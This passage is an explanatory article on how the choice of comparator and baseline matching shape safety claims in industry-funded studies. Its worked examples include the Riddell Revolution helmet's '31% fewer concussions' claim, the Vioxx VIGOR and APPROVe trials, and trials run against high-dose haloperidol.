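# Comparator Choice and Baseline Matching in Industry-Funded Product Safety Studies

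## What a comparison product does in a safety study

Manufacturers of helmets, medicines, cars and, more recently, AI models pay for many of the studies that measure how safe those products are. These studies nearly always report safety as a comparison, such as fewer concussions than with another helmet or fewer side effects than with another drug. The comparator is the product, treatment, group of people or past record that the tested product is compared with, and the baseline is the level of harm that researchers find for the comparator. A claim that a product is "50% safer" therefore depends on the comparator as well as the product, and the company that pays for the study often helps choose the comparator. Much of the argument over industry-funded safety research is about that choice. The rest is about baseline matching, which means making the two sides alike in everything that affects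 the outcome except the feature under test.

A study needs a comparator because a count of injuries alone cannot show what the product did. People heal, age and get better at a sport whatever they are wearing or taking. Drug regulators have set out the principle most fully, in a guideline approved in July 2000 by the International Conference on Harmonisation, through which Europe, Japan and the United States agree common rules for drug testing. The US Food and Drug Administration published the American edition as *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001). Agreement took more than six years, which EFSPI (2024), a European federation of drug-industry statisticians, attributes to the difficulty of the subject. According to the guideline, a comparator group shows what would have happened to the patients without the new treatment, or with a different treatment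 of known effect. These two comparisons can give very different results.

### The arithmetic of "safer"

Write R1 for the rate of harm with the product and R0 for the rate with the comparator. Then:

- Relative risk = R1 / R0
- Relative reduction = 1 − R1 / R0
- Absolute reduction = R0 − R1

A relative risk of 1 means no difference, and anything below 1 favours the product. R0 appears in every formula, so a higher baseline risk enlarges both reductions even if the product is unchanged.

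Take an invented protective product whose users suffer 5 injuries per 100,000 hours of use, and set it against three comparators.

| Comparator | Injuries per 100,000 hours (R0) | Relative risk | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn old model | 10 | 0.50 | 50% | 5 |
| No product | 8 | 0.625 | 37.5% | 3 |
| New rival | 6 | 0.83 | 17% | 1 |

All three percentages are correct, but they apply to different people. The 50% applies to someone deciding whether to replace a worn old model, the 37.5% to someone who now uses nothing, and the 17% to a shopper choosing between two new products. A company that advertises "50% safer" to that shopper is using the wrong comparison. The table also shows more injuries with the worn model than with no product at all, as might happen if its padding has gone and its users take more risks because they trust it.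 Of the 5 injuries avoided in the first row, the owner could have avoided 2 without buying anything, by no longer using the old model.

The choice of comparator can reverse a safety finding. In a 2012 commentary for the James Lind Library, Mann and Djulbegovic cite a pooled analysis in which one class of painkillers had a relative risk of heart and blood-vessel events of 0.92 compared with diclofenac and 1.57 compared with naproxen.

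Relative figures do not show how large a risk is. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, note that a relative risk of 0.75 could mean a fall from 80% to 60% or from 4% to 3%. *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 10* gives an example with the same 17% reduction as the table, in which a risk of 2.4% falls to 2%. That is 4 fewer cases in every 1,000 people, while the reduction in the table is 1 fewer injury in 100,000 hours. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a reporting standard for randomised trials, ask authors to give both relative and absolute figures for a yes-or-no main outcome, because doctors and lay people alike tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative figure. Absolute figures depend on the baseline risk, which varies between populations,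 so they apply less well from one group of users to another.

Every rate also needs a measure of exposure as its denominator, such as hours worn, miles driven or games played. Without it, an equally safe product that people use half as much will look twice as safe. Ten injuries in 200,000 hours and five in 100,000 are the same rate. Higgins and colleagues give the example of 18 heart attacks over 314 person-years (the patients' total follow-up time), which comes to 5.7 per 100 person-years. They call the ratio of two such rates a rate ratio, which is the relative risk in the formulas above. Switching from hours to years doesn't change the ratio, since the unit cancels, but switching from hours to miles may, because a product can change how fast people go. When a harm can recur, counting the people harmed misses repeat events; 35 people with epilepsy, for example, might have 63 seizures in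 a year. An absolute reduction must be stated with its period because, as BCcampus' *Fundamental Statistics* notes, 1% over a month is quite different from 1% over ten years.

### Kinds of comparator

A placebo is a dummy treatment that matches the drug as closely as possible in appearance, weight and taste but does not contain it. Comparing a drug with a placebo lets researchers measure the drug's whole effect and separate its side effects from the symptoms of the disease. To learn much about how it compares with other drugs, they need an active comparator, which is a working treatment or product. The FDA guideline also covers comparison with no treatment and with other doses of the same drug.

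Outside medicine, a convincing placebo is seldom possible, and a fake safety device such as a seat belt would put people at risk. The nearest substitute is to give the comparison group no product. An active comparator may be a rival's current model or the maker's own older model. A test against the older model shows how much the maker's product has improved, but not how it compares with the rest of the market. Some fields use a standard reference product, which a laboratory or standards body specifies so that results from different studies can be compared. The reference stays the same as products on the market improve, so a product can perform much better than the reference and still worse than its competitors.

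The remaining two kinds, the population average and the past record, involve no comparison group inside the study. A population average combines new and old products, and careful and careless users. A past record comes from a time when other things were different too. The FDA guideline classifies both as external controls and would restrict them to cases where the effect is dramatic and the usual course of events is highly predictable. General anaesthesia qualifies because its effect is obvious without a comparison group. In less obvious cases, past records tend to make a new treatment look better than it is, because untreated patients in those records usually fare worse than apparently similar untreated patients in randomised trials. This may be because trials admit people who are less sick.

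### Confounding, randomisation and chance

Suppose teenagers suffer 10 injuries per 100,000 hours and adults 5, whichever product they use. If the adults have the new product and the teenagers the old one, a study will find 50% fewer injuries with the new product, even though it has no effect on safety. This is an example of confounding, in which the groups differ in something other than the product that also affects the outcome.

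Randomisation assigns people to groups by chance, so age, skill, recklessness and unmeasured traits do not systematically favour either group. The groups may still differ somewhat, but Hopewell and colleagues stress that any such difference is due to chance, not bias, and that the groups are usually roughly comparable in trials of several hundred people or more. This works only if the staff who enrol people cannot foresee the next assignment. Randomisation also does not prevent bias after assignment. An observer who knows which patients take the active drug may look harder for side effects in them, which is why researchers try to keep both patients and observers unaware of the assignments (blinding).

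Randomisation does not correct for a badly chosen comparator. A flawless randomised trial against a worn old model gives an unbiased estimate only of the improvement over that model. The James Lind Library commentary likewise states that strict random allocation controls the bias in who gets which treatment, but that the choice of comparator has no precise mathematical solution.

Researchers express the uncertainty due to chance as a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. When injuries are rare, the interval's width depends mainly on how many the study recorded. Suppose the invented product and each comparator are used for one million hours, with 50 injuries among the product's users, 60 among the rival's and 100 among the old model's. The standard error of the natural logarithm of the relative risk is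 commonly approximated as √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the two injury counts. Against the old model, the relative risk is 0.50, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.70. Against the rival, it is 0.83, with an interval from 0.57 to 1.21, so the product could be 43% safer than the rival or 21% more dangerous. The same amount of testing therefore gives a firm result against the weak comparator and an inconclusive one against the strong comparator. To settle the second comparison, the company would need about ten times the hours, which would narrow the interval to between 0.74 and 0.94.

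The interval covers chance alone. In the example of the teenagers and adults, more hours would only make the wrong answer look more precise.

An imprecise study can also help a company that hopes to show its product does no more harm than the comparator, because a study too small or careless to detect a difference will find none. The FDA guideline defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective one, and extends the idea to harm. Researchers who want to show that a drug does not cause a certain side effect should ordinarily include a comparator that does. If the side effect does not appear in the comparator group either, they know their study could not have detected it.

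### Three tests of a comparator

Three questions therefore apply to any comparator: whether the researchers documented it, whether they matched it, and whether it is relevant to the person reading the result.

Documentation means recording the comparison product's exact model, age, condition and settings (for a drug, the dose and schedule) in enough detail for someone else to repeat the comparison. Without these details, nobody can apply the other two tests properly. Hopewell and colleagues ask for them in trial reports and cite evidence that authors describe the comparator less carefully than the treatment they are testing. In a review of 214 trials in children, descriptions of the tested treatment averaged 8.45 on a completeness checklist, and descriptions of standard care averaged 5.81. In a study of Riddell football helmets, the older helmets used for comparison were of unknown age and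 condition.

A matched comparator group resembles the product group in everything else that could affect the outcome, including how people use the item, both at the start and during the study. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a companion standard for trial protocols, explains that in drug trials, too low a dose of the comparator exaggerates the new drug's relative benefit, and too high a dose hides its relative harm. The equivalent for a physical product might be comparing a new item that a technician fits and adjusts with an old one that users strapped on themselves.

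A comparison product's relevance depends on what the user would otherwise have, which differs between users. If one school owns ten-year-old helmets and another buys new ones every season, a comparison with a worn old model is useful to the first school but misleads the second. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with "usual care", which varies so much between hospitals that, under both standards, papers should describe what it consisted of.

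A comparator can pass one of these tests and fail another. Researchers can document and match an old model perfectly even though no shop still sells it. A national average may be close to what a typical user faces, but it combines unknown products and dissimilar people.

### Who chooses, and why

Sponsors usually take part in designing the studies they commission. Hopewell and colleagues cite a survey in which trial authors reported on 200 trials funded entirely by industry. Funders had taken part in designing 173 of them (87%). The comparator is part of the design, but the survey figure does not show who made the final decision on it.

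Many of the reasons for choosing a particular comparator are legitimate. A company that wants to sell a drug in a region needs comparators that are acceptable there. Ethics also limits the choice. Under the FDA guideline, a placebo is generally inappropriate where an existing treatment prevents death or irreversible harm, with rare exceptions such as a standard therapy so toxic that many patients refuse it. Cost favors a placebo, because placebo trials can detect an effect with fewer participants than any other design with a concurrent comparison group. A trial comparing two working drugs must be much larger because the difference between them is smaller. Availability matters too, since a rival's product may not yet be on sale when the study begins, or a newer version may have replaced it by the time the study ends.

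Commercial reasons often point to the same comparators. A weak comparator makes the study cheaper and the effect larger, so an outsider cannot infer the motive from the choice. Mann and Djulbegovic, in the James Lind Library commentary, hold that some comparisons are deliberately unfair, usually to make a new treatment look preferable, but they also accept that researchers, sponsors, patients and regulators may have different views about the right comparator. It would help to have a written reason for the choice before the results are in. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* reports that 76% of the protocols in one sample of 108 from 2016 explained the choice of comparator, as did 83% in another sample of 292.

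## Older products of unknown age and condition

In 2002 Riddell, one of the two companies that dominate the American football helmet market, launched the Revolution. It had thicker foam than Riddell's older VSR4, and its shell sat further from the head. Over three seasons, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) compared high school players who wore the Revolution with players in helmets their schools already owned. Riddell then advertised that the Revolution reduced the risk of concussion by 31%, although nobody knew how old the comparison helmets were. A competitor, a federal agency and several groups of customers later challenged the figure, and the records of those disputes show in unusual detail how a company-funded comparison came about.

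### The Revolution study

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin stated in *Riddell, Inc. v. Schutt Sports, Inc* (2010) that Riddell's research grant included salary support for two leading authors, Micky Collins and Mark Lovell. Another author, Thad Ide, was Riddell's top engineer, according to Coach & A.D.'s *Senator Questioning Helmet Manufacturers’ Claims*. Three of the authors also co-owned ImPACT, which sold the computerised test of mental function they used to track players' recovery. Under a 2003 agreement, Riddell would earn money on any ImPACT sale that began with a Riddell contact.

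*Examining concussion rates and return to play in high school football players* (Collins, Lovell and colleagues, 2006) covered 2,141 players in western Pennsylvania. Of the 1,173 who wore the Revolution, 62 (5.3%) had a concussion, compared with 74 (7.6%) of the 968 who wore helmets the authors called standard, a difference of 2.3 percentage points. The 31% reduction comes from the relative risk of 0.69, which had a 95% confidence interval from 0.499 to 0.958. Even if the study had no faults, the true reduction could have been as small as 4% or as large as 50%.

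The study did not assign helmets at random. According to the court, the researchers let players choose their own, citing ethical reasons. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (2013), the US agency that polices advertising, describe the groups as teams, some of which received new Revolutions while the others kept their existing helmets.

The comparison group also shrank before publication, while the Revolution group stayed at 1,173 players. An internal report from 2004 listed 1,034 players in traditional helmets with a concussion rate of 7.16%, which was not significantly different from the Revolution group's rate. The published paper lists 968 players with a rate of 7.6%, and the difference is statistically significant. Both percentages correspond to 74 concussed players, so dropping 66 players did not lower the number of concussions, although about five would be expected in a typical group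 of that size. With all 1,034 players, the relative risk would have been 0.74, with an interval from roughly 0.53 to 1.02.

There could be a good reason for the exclusions, such as that the players never took the field. The court noted that Schutt, the competitor in the case, had offered no evidence that the exclusions were scientifically improper. But customers who later sued Riddell complained in *In Re Riddell Concussion Reduction Litigation* (2015) that it was still unclear why those 66 players were excluded. The statistical significance of the result depended on excluding them.

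### What the researchers knew about the old helmets

The comparison helmets came from school inventories and were not necessarily new. A member of the reconditioners' trade association refurbished and recertified them each year. They included older models by Riddell and its competitors, according to Deubert, Cohen and Lynch in *Protecting and Promoting the Health of NFL Players*. The helmets' age was unknown. One of the journal's reviewers wrote before publication that this gap "invalidates any comparison", since a new helmet absorbs impacts better than an old one. A commenter whose remarks the journal printed with the article called the gap a serious, if not fatal, flaw.

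Yearly recertification did not settle the question of a helmet's condition, and it had little to do with concussion. Schwarz (2010) described the process in *As Injuries Rise, Scant Oversight of Helmet Safety*, written for *The New York Times*. Workers removed and washed the padding, checked for cracks, repainted the shell and reassembled the helmet with used or new parts. They then dropped a random sample of about 3% of the helmets from 60 inches. That test measures protection against forces that would fracture a skull, and about 1 reconditioned helmet in 300 failed it. The customers' complaint alleges that reconditioners rarely replace the foam, which wears out. Helmets with a recertification sticker could therefore vary widely in age and condition. Schwarz reported that in the 2009 season players wore more than 100,000 helmets that were over ten years old, including thousands that were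 close to 20.

Riddell had a partial answer to the objection. The schools reused the Revolutions in 2003 and 2004, after the same kind of reconditioning, so the comparison was fully "new against old" only in the first season. If newness had produced the difference in concussion rates, the difference should have been largest that season, but the researchers' pilot report for 2002 gave nearly identical rates for the two groups. This is only weak evidence against wear as the main explanation, because a single season probably supplied about a third of the 136 concussions, too few to distinguish a 31% reduction from none.

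### How much of the 31% wear could explain

Invented figures show what the missing ages might conceal. Suppose that a third of the comparison helmets were new, with a concussion risk of 6.0%, and two-thirds were worn, with a risk of 8.4%. The risk for the whole group is then

(1/3 × 6.0%) + (2/3 × 8.4%) = 7.6%,

which is the rate that the researchers reported. Against the new helmets alone, however, the Revolution's 5.3% is a reduction of only 12%. Of the 2.3 points between the two groups, 0.7 would come from the design and 1.6 from the worn helmets.

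The answer depends heavily on the share of worn helmets, which nobody recorded. In every row of the table, worn helmets are 40% riskier than new ones of the same type and the overall rate is 7.6%. Only the share of worn helmets changes.

| Share of comparison helmets that were worn | Risk in new comparison helmets | Risk in worn comparison helmets | Reduction with the Revolution, new against new |
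|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | – | 30% |
| One-third | 6.7% | 9.4% | 21% |
| Two-thirds | 6.0% | 8.4% | 12% |
| All | 5.4% | 7.6% | 2% |

The first row gives 30% instead of 31% because it uses the rounded rates. All four rows fit the published result equally well. All four are also calculated as if every Revolution were new, which overstates the effect of wear in the second and third seasons.

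It is hard to say whether worn helmets really are 40% riskier. In *Influence of Long-Term Use of American Football Helmets on Concussion Risk*, Zhang, Mitsui and colleagues (2024) used video to reconstruct five collisions that had injured players at a Japanese university. They simulated each collision with the padding properties of a new Riddell helmet and with those of a helmet that players had used for 18 months. The estimated concussion risk was between 1% and 44% lower with the new helmet. The invented figures above imply a 29% reduction, which is within that range, but five collisions are too few for a statistically significant result. All five had also caused a concussion, so the simulations cannot show how often a hit that would be harmless with a new helmet is harmful with a worn one.

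Field evidence suggests a smaller effect, at least where schools maintain their helmets. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, reported on a national study of 2,900 high school football concussions. Injured players in helmets reconditioned within the previous 12 months had similar outcomes to those in new helmets, while players in old helmets without recent reconditioning did worse. However, the researchers compared symptoms and recovery among players with concussions, not the risk of getting one. The Nation's Health noted that age data were missing for about 26% of the helmets.

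The best direct test is *Protective equipment and player characteristics associated with the incidence of sport-related concussion* (McGuine, Hetzel and colleagues, 2014), which followed Wisconsin high school players over two seasons. Athletic trainers noted each helmet's brand and model, and also its year of purchase, which the Pittsburgh data lacked. According to Education Week, 115 of 1,332 players had a concussion in the first season, and the rate did not differ by helmet age. Schools had bought 39% of the helmets in the previous two years and 28% between 2002 and 2008. The finding was the same after the second season, by which time the researchers had recorded 211 concussions among more than 2,000 players, according to Athletic Business' *Study*.

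That is reassuring, within limits. Suppose the oldest and newest groups had shown the same concussion rate over both seasons, with helmet ages in the same proportions as in the first season. The interval for their relative risk would still run from about 0.72 to 1.40, so a 40% higher risk in the older helmets is about the smallest increase the Wisconsin data could rule out. The oldest helmets there were also only about ten years old, and some school inventories elsewhere included much older ones.

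### Younger players and uncounted hits

The concussed players in the comparison group were also younger than those in the Revolution group. The difference was statistically significant, and Collins and colleagues acknowledged that it may have raised the comparison group's concussion rate. One of the journal's reviewers wrote that younger players tended to wear the older helmets and might be more susceptible to concussion. Player age, unlike helmet age, was known, so Collins and colleagues could in principle have compared players of the same age.

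The researchers also did not count head impacts, which could bias the result in either direction. In their complaint, the customers suggest that linemen were more likely to choose the Revolution because of its large shell, and they criticise the study for not separating the results by position. Linemen take many hits, but these are often milder than the hits running backs or receivers take. If Revolution wearers took more hits in total, the study may have understated the helmet's benefit.

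Finally, everyone knew who was wearing which helmet. Robert Cantu, a doctor at Boston University and a vice president of the football industry's standards body, told Schwarz that reports of concussion among high school players are notoriously inaccurate. Many players don't report their symptoms, and one who trusts his new helmet may be more likely than others to dismiss a headache.

### The 31% in advertisements and in court

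The study's authors were more cautious than Riddell. Two of them wrote that their limited sample kept them from making a more conclusive statement. According to the customers' complaint, UPMC struck a line about better protection from Riddell's draft press release and wanted the company to use the absolute figure of 2.3%. Joe Maroon, a UPMC neurosurgeon and co-author, told *The New York Times*, in a report reprinted by Coach & A.D., that Riddell should not market the 31% figure without the study's limitations. Riddell's chief executive replied that the company stood behind the research. Riddell also argued to Deubert and colleagues that the small absolute reduction was important because, by the study authors' extrapolation, it could mean 18,600 to 46,500 fewer concussions a year among 1.5 million high school players.

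Many of the advertisements gave the 31% without a comparator, and others referred to "traditional" helmets. Some gave 41% instead, a figure from an exploratory analysis that excluded players with actual or estimated earlier concussions. Riddell also used the number to sell other models, including youth helmets, although the researchers had tested only the Revolution and only on high school players. Its sales training slides put the 31% and 41% beside the names of Schutt's high-end helmets, which the study had not covered. The Revolution sold for $50 more than Riddell's earlier helmets, and the company attributed the premium to both the technology and the study.

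Schutt challenged the claim after Riddell sued it over patents. In July 2010 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin ruled for Riddell on the advertising. Schutt had no evidence that the statements had confused any buyer, so it had to prove them literally false. Judge Barbara Crabb accepted that the unknown age of the comparison helmets and Schutt's other objections were reasons to doubt the paper. But a journal had published it over many of the same objections, and Schutt's expert had not explained why they were serious enough to make it unreliable. Schutt also argued that an unqualified "31%" implied a test against its own best helmets. Crabb held that omitting the comparator might mislead people without making the statement literally false. She found only one mailing literally false, because it credited the result to the Revolution Youth helmet. She added that Schutt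 had lost by choosing the easiest route to proof, and that Riddell's advertisements were not "particularly open and honest".

In an April 2013 letter to Riddell's lawyer, Federal Trade Commission staff concluded that the study did not prove a 31% reduction compared with other varsity helmets, the kind that high school players wear, and proved nothing about youth helmets. They cited the lack of random assignment and the younger age of the concussed players in the comparison group, both of which the authors had acknowledged. The staff did not cite the age of the comparison helmets, although a footnote mentions that they had further questions about the study's reliability.

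The staff nevertheless recommended no enforcement action. Riddell had stopped using the figure, and laboratory tests that Virginia Tech published in 2011 and 2012 appeared to show the Revolution performing much better than the VSR4 when a blow drives the head in a straight line. The tests did not cover blows that twist the head. The staff stressed that they were criticising only the use of the results for unqualified claims, not Riddell's attempt to build a better helmet or the researchers' work. The laboratory evidence also had a comparator problem, because the VSR4 helmets in the first round of Virginia Tech tests were used, though in good condition, according to Medical Xpress (2011).

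Riddell gave Deubert and colleagues a different reason for dropping the 31% figure, saying it was no longer relevant because the comparison helmets "had largely been phased out of the market". That is reasonable for shoppers choosing between new models, though the comparison had never been much use to them. It is less convincing for schools, which keep helmets long after shops stop selling them. In 2011 the VSR4 was no longer on public sale, but college and professional players still wore it, and a year earlier Schwarz had found a New York high school with helmets made in 1991. The Pittsburgh comparison was still relevant to those players, but no one had documented it.

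The consumer lawsuits did not settle the question either. A judge in New Jersey dismissed a class action in January 2015 because the complaint was too vague, but let the plaintiffs refile, according to Truth in Advertising's *Riddell Revolution Football Helmets*. Part of the amended case survived. The 2015 legal blog post *overclaiming study results to apply to unstudied product can be false/misleading* explains that the judge found it plausible that two kinds of claim were misleading: that Riddell's "concussion reduction technology" protected young players better than other helmets did, and that the study's results applied to youth helmets. The two sides agreed to a final dismissal in May 2017 without disclosing their reasons, Top Class Actions reported.

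In West Virginia, a youth football club won an early ruling against Riddell, but the judge reconsidered after an appeals court decided, in a case about joint supplements, that marketing is not literally false if it accurately describes the findings of reasonable scientific experts. The judge dismissed the club's complaint in August 2015, with permission to amend it, according to Sports Litigation Alert's *Court Rules for Riddell in Consumer Fraud Case after Reconsidering Original Decision* (2015). None of these rulings decided whether the Revolution prevents concussions.

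### Old and new designs in similar condition

Later research on college players came closer to separating the design from the age of the helmet. Rowson and Duma (2012), in *The Virginia Tech Response*, analysed nine years of data from their university's team. Each player had received a new helmet, either a VSR4 or a Revolution, with sensors that recorded every head impact, and the same physician made all the diagnoses. Over 308 player-years and 153,486 impacts, the risk of concussion was 85% lower with the Revolution. These conditions address several of the Pittsburgh study's faults, including the unknown age of the helmets. But the result appeared in a short reply to a critic, without the number of concussions or a confidence interval. Working back from the reported test statistic gives a rough interval of 14% to 97% for the reduction, so the result is consistent with a reduction of 31%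 or even less.

In *Can helmet design reduce the risk of concussion in football?* (2014), Rowson, Duma and colleagues extended the comparison to 1,833 players who played on eight college teams between 2005 and 2010. The players' sensors recorded nearly 1.3 million impacts, and medical staff diagnosed 64 concussions.

| | VSR4 | Revolution | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head impacts | 322,725 | 958,719 | – |
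| Concussions | 27 | 37 | – |
| Concussions per 100,000 impacts | 8.37 | 3.86 | 54% |
| Players with a concussion | 4.47% | 2.82% | 37% |

The authors emphasised the 54% figure, which has an interval from 24% to 72%. The 37% is close to Riddell's 31% and more directly comparable with it, because both count players rather than impacts. The gap between 54% and 37% arises because Revolution wearers took more hits per season. Counting hits is an improvement, but it treats them all alike. The hardest impacts recorded in the Revolution were weaker for linemen than for quarterbacks or running backs, so a helmet popular with linemen would take many mild impacts and look safer per impact. Rowson and colleagues compared impact severity by position, and the VSR4 did worse at every position, but they gave concussion rates only for all positions together.

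The 2014 study also warrants caution because it was a retrospective analysis without random assignment. According to the paper, the colleges cared for their helmets and replaced them regularly, which narrows the difference in condition but doesn't show that the two groups' helmets were equally old. Virginia Tech's players from 2005 to 2010 appear in both analyses, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Four authors had a financial interest in the sensors, which were also part of a Riddell product.

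Even so, the college studies make it likely that the Revolution protected players better than a VSR4 in similar condition. That supports the direction of the Pittsburgh result and makes it less likely that worn padding produced all of it. The 31% figure remains unverified because it came from younger players and a mixture of helmets that nobody can now reconstruct.

In the Wisconsin study, McGuine and colleagues found no difference in concussion rates between wearers of Riddell, Schutt and Xenith helmets, most of them fairly recent models. The customers' complaint in *In Re Riddell Concussion Reduction Litigation* describes the helmets compared as similar modern ones, so the result is little evidence of whether the Revolution improved on its predecessor. The Wisconsin results also raise doubt about the laboratory ratings that had reassured the Federal Trade Commission's staff. According to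 MomsTeam, a youth sports safety site, helmets that Virginia Tech rated four or five stars did no better on the field than those with three, and if anything slightly worse.

Add-on padding, a soft cover that players strap over the helmet, allows a cleaner test because each helmet can serve as its own comparator. In *How Shell Add-On Products Influence Varsity Football Helmet Performance?*, Stark, Begonia and colleagues (2024) struck two current helmet models with a pendulum, first bare and then with each of three covers, at the same places and speeds. The standard Guardian Cap, the XT, lowered the estimated risk of concussion by an average of 15.5%, which was not statistically significant. The reduction was 52.8% on the Riddell SpeedFlex and 0.8% on the Schutt F7 VTD. Although the researchers had documented and matched both baselines, a company could truthfully advertise either number.

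## The wrong drug, the wrong dose or the most harmful rival

Drug trials rarely share the faults of the Pittsburgh helmet study. Researchers usually record the comparison drug's name, dose and schedule, and they assign patients at random. The results can still mislead if the comparison drug has unmeasured effects, or if patients take too much or too little of it. In tobacco research, the usual comparator is the cigarette, and a dangerous product can look safe beside it.

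### Vioxx against naproxen

Naproxen and similar painkillers block cyclooxygenase (COX), an enzyme with two main forms. COX-2 promotes inflammation and pain. COX-1 helps maintain the stomach lining and makes platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, stick together. Naproxen blocks both forms, so it relieves pain but can cause ulcers and bleeding. Merck hoped that its drug rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, would spare the stomach because it acts selectively on COX-2.

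Merck sponsored the VIGOR trial to test whether its drug rofecoxib caused less gastrointestinal harm than naproxen. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (2000), randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to 50 mg of rofecoxib or 1,000 mg of naproxen a day. Dummy pills hid the assignments from patients and doctors, and the median follow-up was nine months. The naproxen dose was standard, but the rofecoxib dose was twice the maximum that the FDA had approved for long-term use, which made it harder for rofecoxib to show less gastrointestinal harm.

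The two drugs relieved arthritis about equally well, but their side effects differed. The table gives events per 100 patient-years. Its last row comes from Primary Care Notebook's *VIGOR study*, a reference page for doctors.

| | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Difference with rofecoxib |
|---|---|---|---|
| All confirmed ulcers, bleeds and similar events | 2.1 | 4.5 | 2.4 fewer |
| Severe cases among them | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 fewer |
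| Serious clotting events, such as heart attacks | 1.67 | 0.70 | 0.97 more |

Rofecoxib prevented one stomach event for about every 42 patients who took it for a year instead of naproxen. The extra clots among patients on rofecoxib slightly outnumbered the severe stomach events it prevented.

Heart attacks affected 0.4% of the rofecoxib group and 0.1% of the naproxen group. For stomach events, Bombardier and colleagues divided the rofecoxib rate by the naproxen rate, which gave a relative risk of 0.5. For heart attacks, they reversed the comparison and divided the naproxen rate by the rofecoxib rate, which gave 0.2 (confidence interval 0.1 to 0.7). If they had kept the first order, the reported risk would have been four or five times as high with rofecoxib. The two ratios are mathematically equivalent, but the published one makes naproxen look protective instead of making rofecoxib look harmful.

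A serious argument supported the published version. Naproxen hinders platelet clumping and rofecoxib does not, so naproxen might protect the heart. The researchers had anticipated this, and independent committees reviewed heart and blood-vessel events for a later pooled analysis. The trial excluded people who took aspirin, which protects some patients from heart attacks. About 4% of participants met the FDA's criteria for low-dose aspirin based on their medical history but were not taking it, and they had 38% of the heart attacks. Among everyone else, the heart attack rates were 0.2% with rofecoxib and 0.1% with naproxen, a difference that was not statistically significant. After seeing the results, Merck told investigators in its other trials to let patients use low-dose aspirin.

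VIGOR could not test the argument because it had no placebo group. Its patients needed regular treatment for pain, so a year on placebo would have been hard to justify. We therefore don't know the rate of clotting events these patients would have had untreated. The table shows what four invented values for that rate would imply.

| Untreated rate per 100 patient-years (invented) | Relative risk with rofecoxib | Relative risk with naproxen |
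|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| 1.10 | 1.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.70 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

In the first row, rofecoxib is harmless and naproxen prevents more than half of all clotting events. In the third, naproxen has no effect on the risk and rofecoxib more than doubles it. In the last, both drugs are harmful. Every row gives the ratio of 2.4 between the two drugs that VIGOR found, and a larger trial of the same design would only have measured that ratio more precisely.

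Naproxen carried the lower risk of a heart attack in every row, so a patient choosing between these two drugs at these doses did not need to know which row was right. But it mattered to anyone comparing rofecoxib with a different painkiller or with no drug.

### What the placebo trial found

Other trials at first seemed to support the idea that naproxen was protective. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) describes a pooled analysis of 23 rofecoxib trials with more than 28,000 patients, which found no significant increase in risk compared with placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen. But those patients contributed only about 14,000 patient-years, an average of six months each. A later pooled analysis suggested that any protection from naproxen was probably too small to explain the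 whole VIGOR result.

Better evidence came from APPROVe, a trial Merck funded to learn whether rofecoxib could prevent bowel polyps from returning. Its participants did not expect to need long-term anti-inflammatory treatment, so the researchers could give half of them a placebo for three years. The others took 25 mg of rofecoxib a day, the highest dose recommended for long-term use and half the dose in VIGOR.

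Among 1,287 people on rofecoxib, 46 had a confirmed clotting event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92 (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). The researchers stopped the trial about two months early, in September 2004, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide. MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity* reports 76 events with rofecoxib and 46 with placebo in the final analysis, which included at least a year of follow-up after treatment ended.

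Bresalier and colleagues reported that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months. The relative risk was 1.18 in the first half of the trial and 4.45 in the second. Most of the increase came from the comparator. The rofecoxib rate rose from 1.33 to 1.71, while the placebo rate fell from 1.13 to 0.38. The lower placebo rate was based on six events. If the placebo rate had stayed at its overall average, the relative risk in the second half would have been about 2.2. The evidence that rofecoxib was riskier than placebo is therefore much stronger than the evidence about when the risk began.

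APPROVe showed that naproxen's protection could not fully explain VIGOR's result, at least for long-term use, and that the danger was not confined to VIGOR's double dose. It did not measure naproxen's effect. Dividing APPROVe's 1.92 by VIGOR's 2.4 suggests that naproxen lowers the risk by about 20%, but the uncertainty in APPROVe's figure alone allows anything from a 50% reduction to a 30% increase. Even that range is too narrow, because the two trials also differed in dose, duration and patients.

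The same question arose with etoricoxib, another COX-2 drug. In the MEDAL trial, researchers compared it with diclofenac in more than 34,000 people with arthritis and detected no difference in heart and blood-vessel events. The James Lind Library commentary cites critics who called this result predictable because diclofenac's side effects resemble those of a COX-2 drug. They thought naproxen would have been the better comparator. The trial was still useful to patients who would otherwise have taken diclofenac, but it could not show that etoricoxib was safe for the heart, because two drugs that raise the risk equally would also show no difference.

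### Haloperidol at 20 mg a day

The dose of the comparison drug can favor the new drug even when the comparison drug is a reasonable choice. Haloperidol, an older treatment for schizophrenia, can cause tremor, stiffness and restlessness, and higher doses make these movement disorders more likely. The James Lind Library commentary describes a 2002 review in which Safer identified eight trials, sponsored by three companies, that compared newer drugs with a fixed dose of 20 mg of haloperidol a day. Predictably, patients on the newer drugs had fewer movement disorders.

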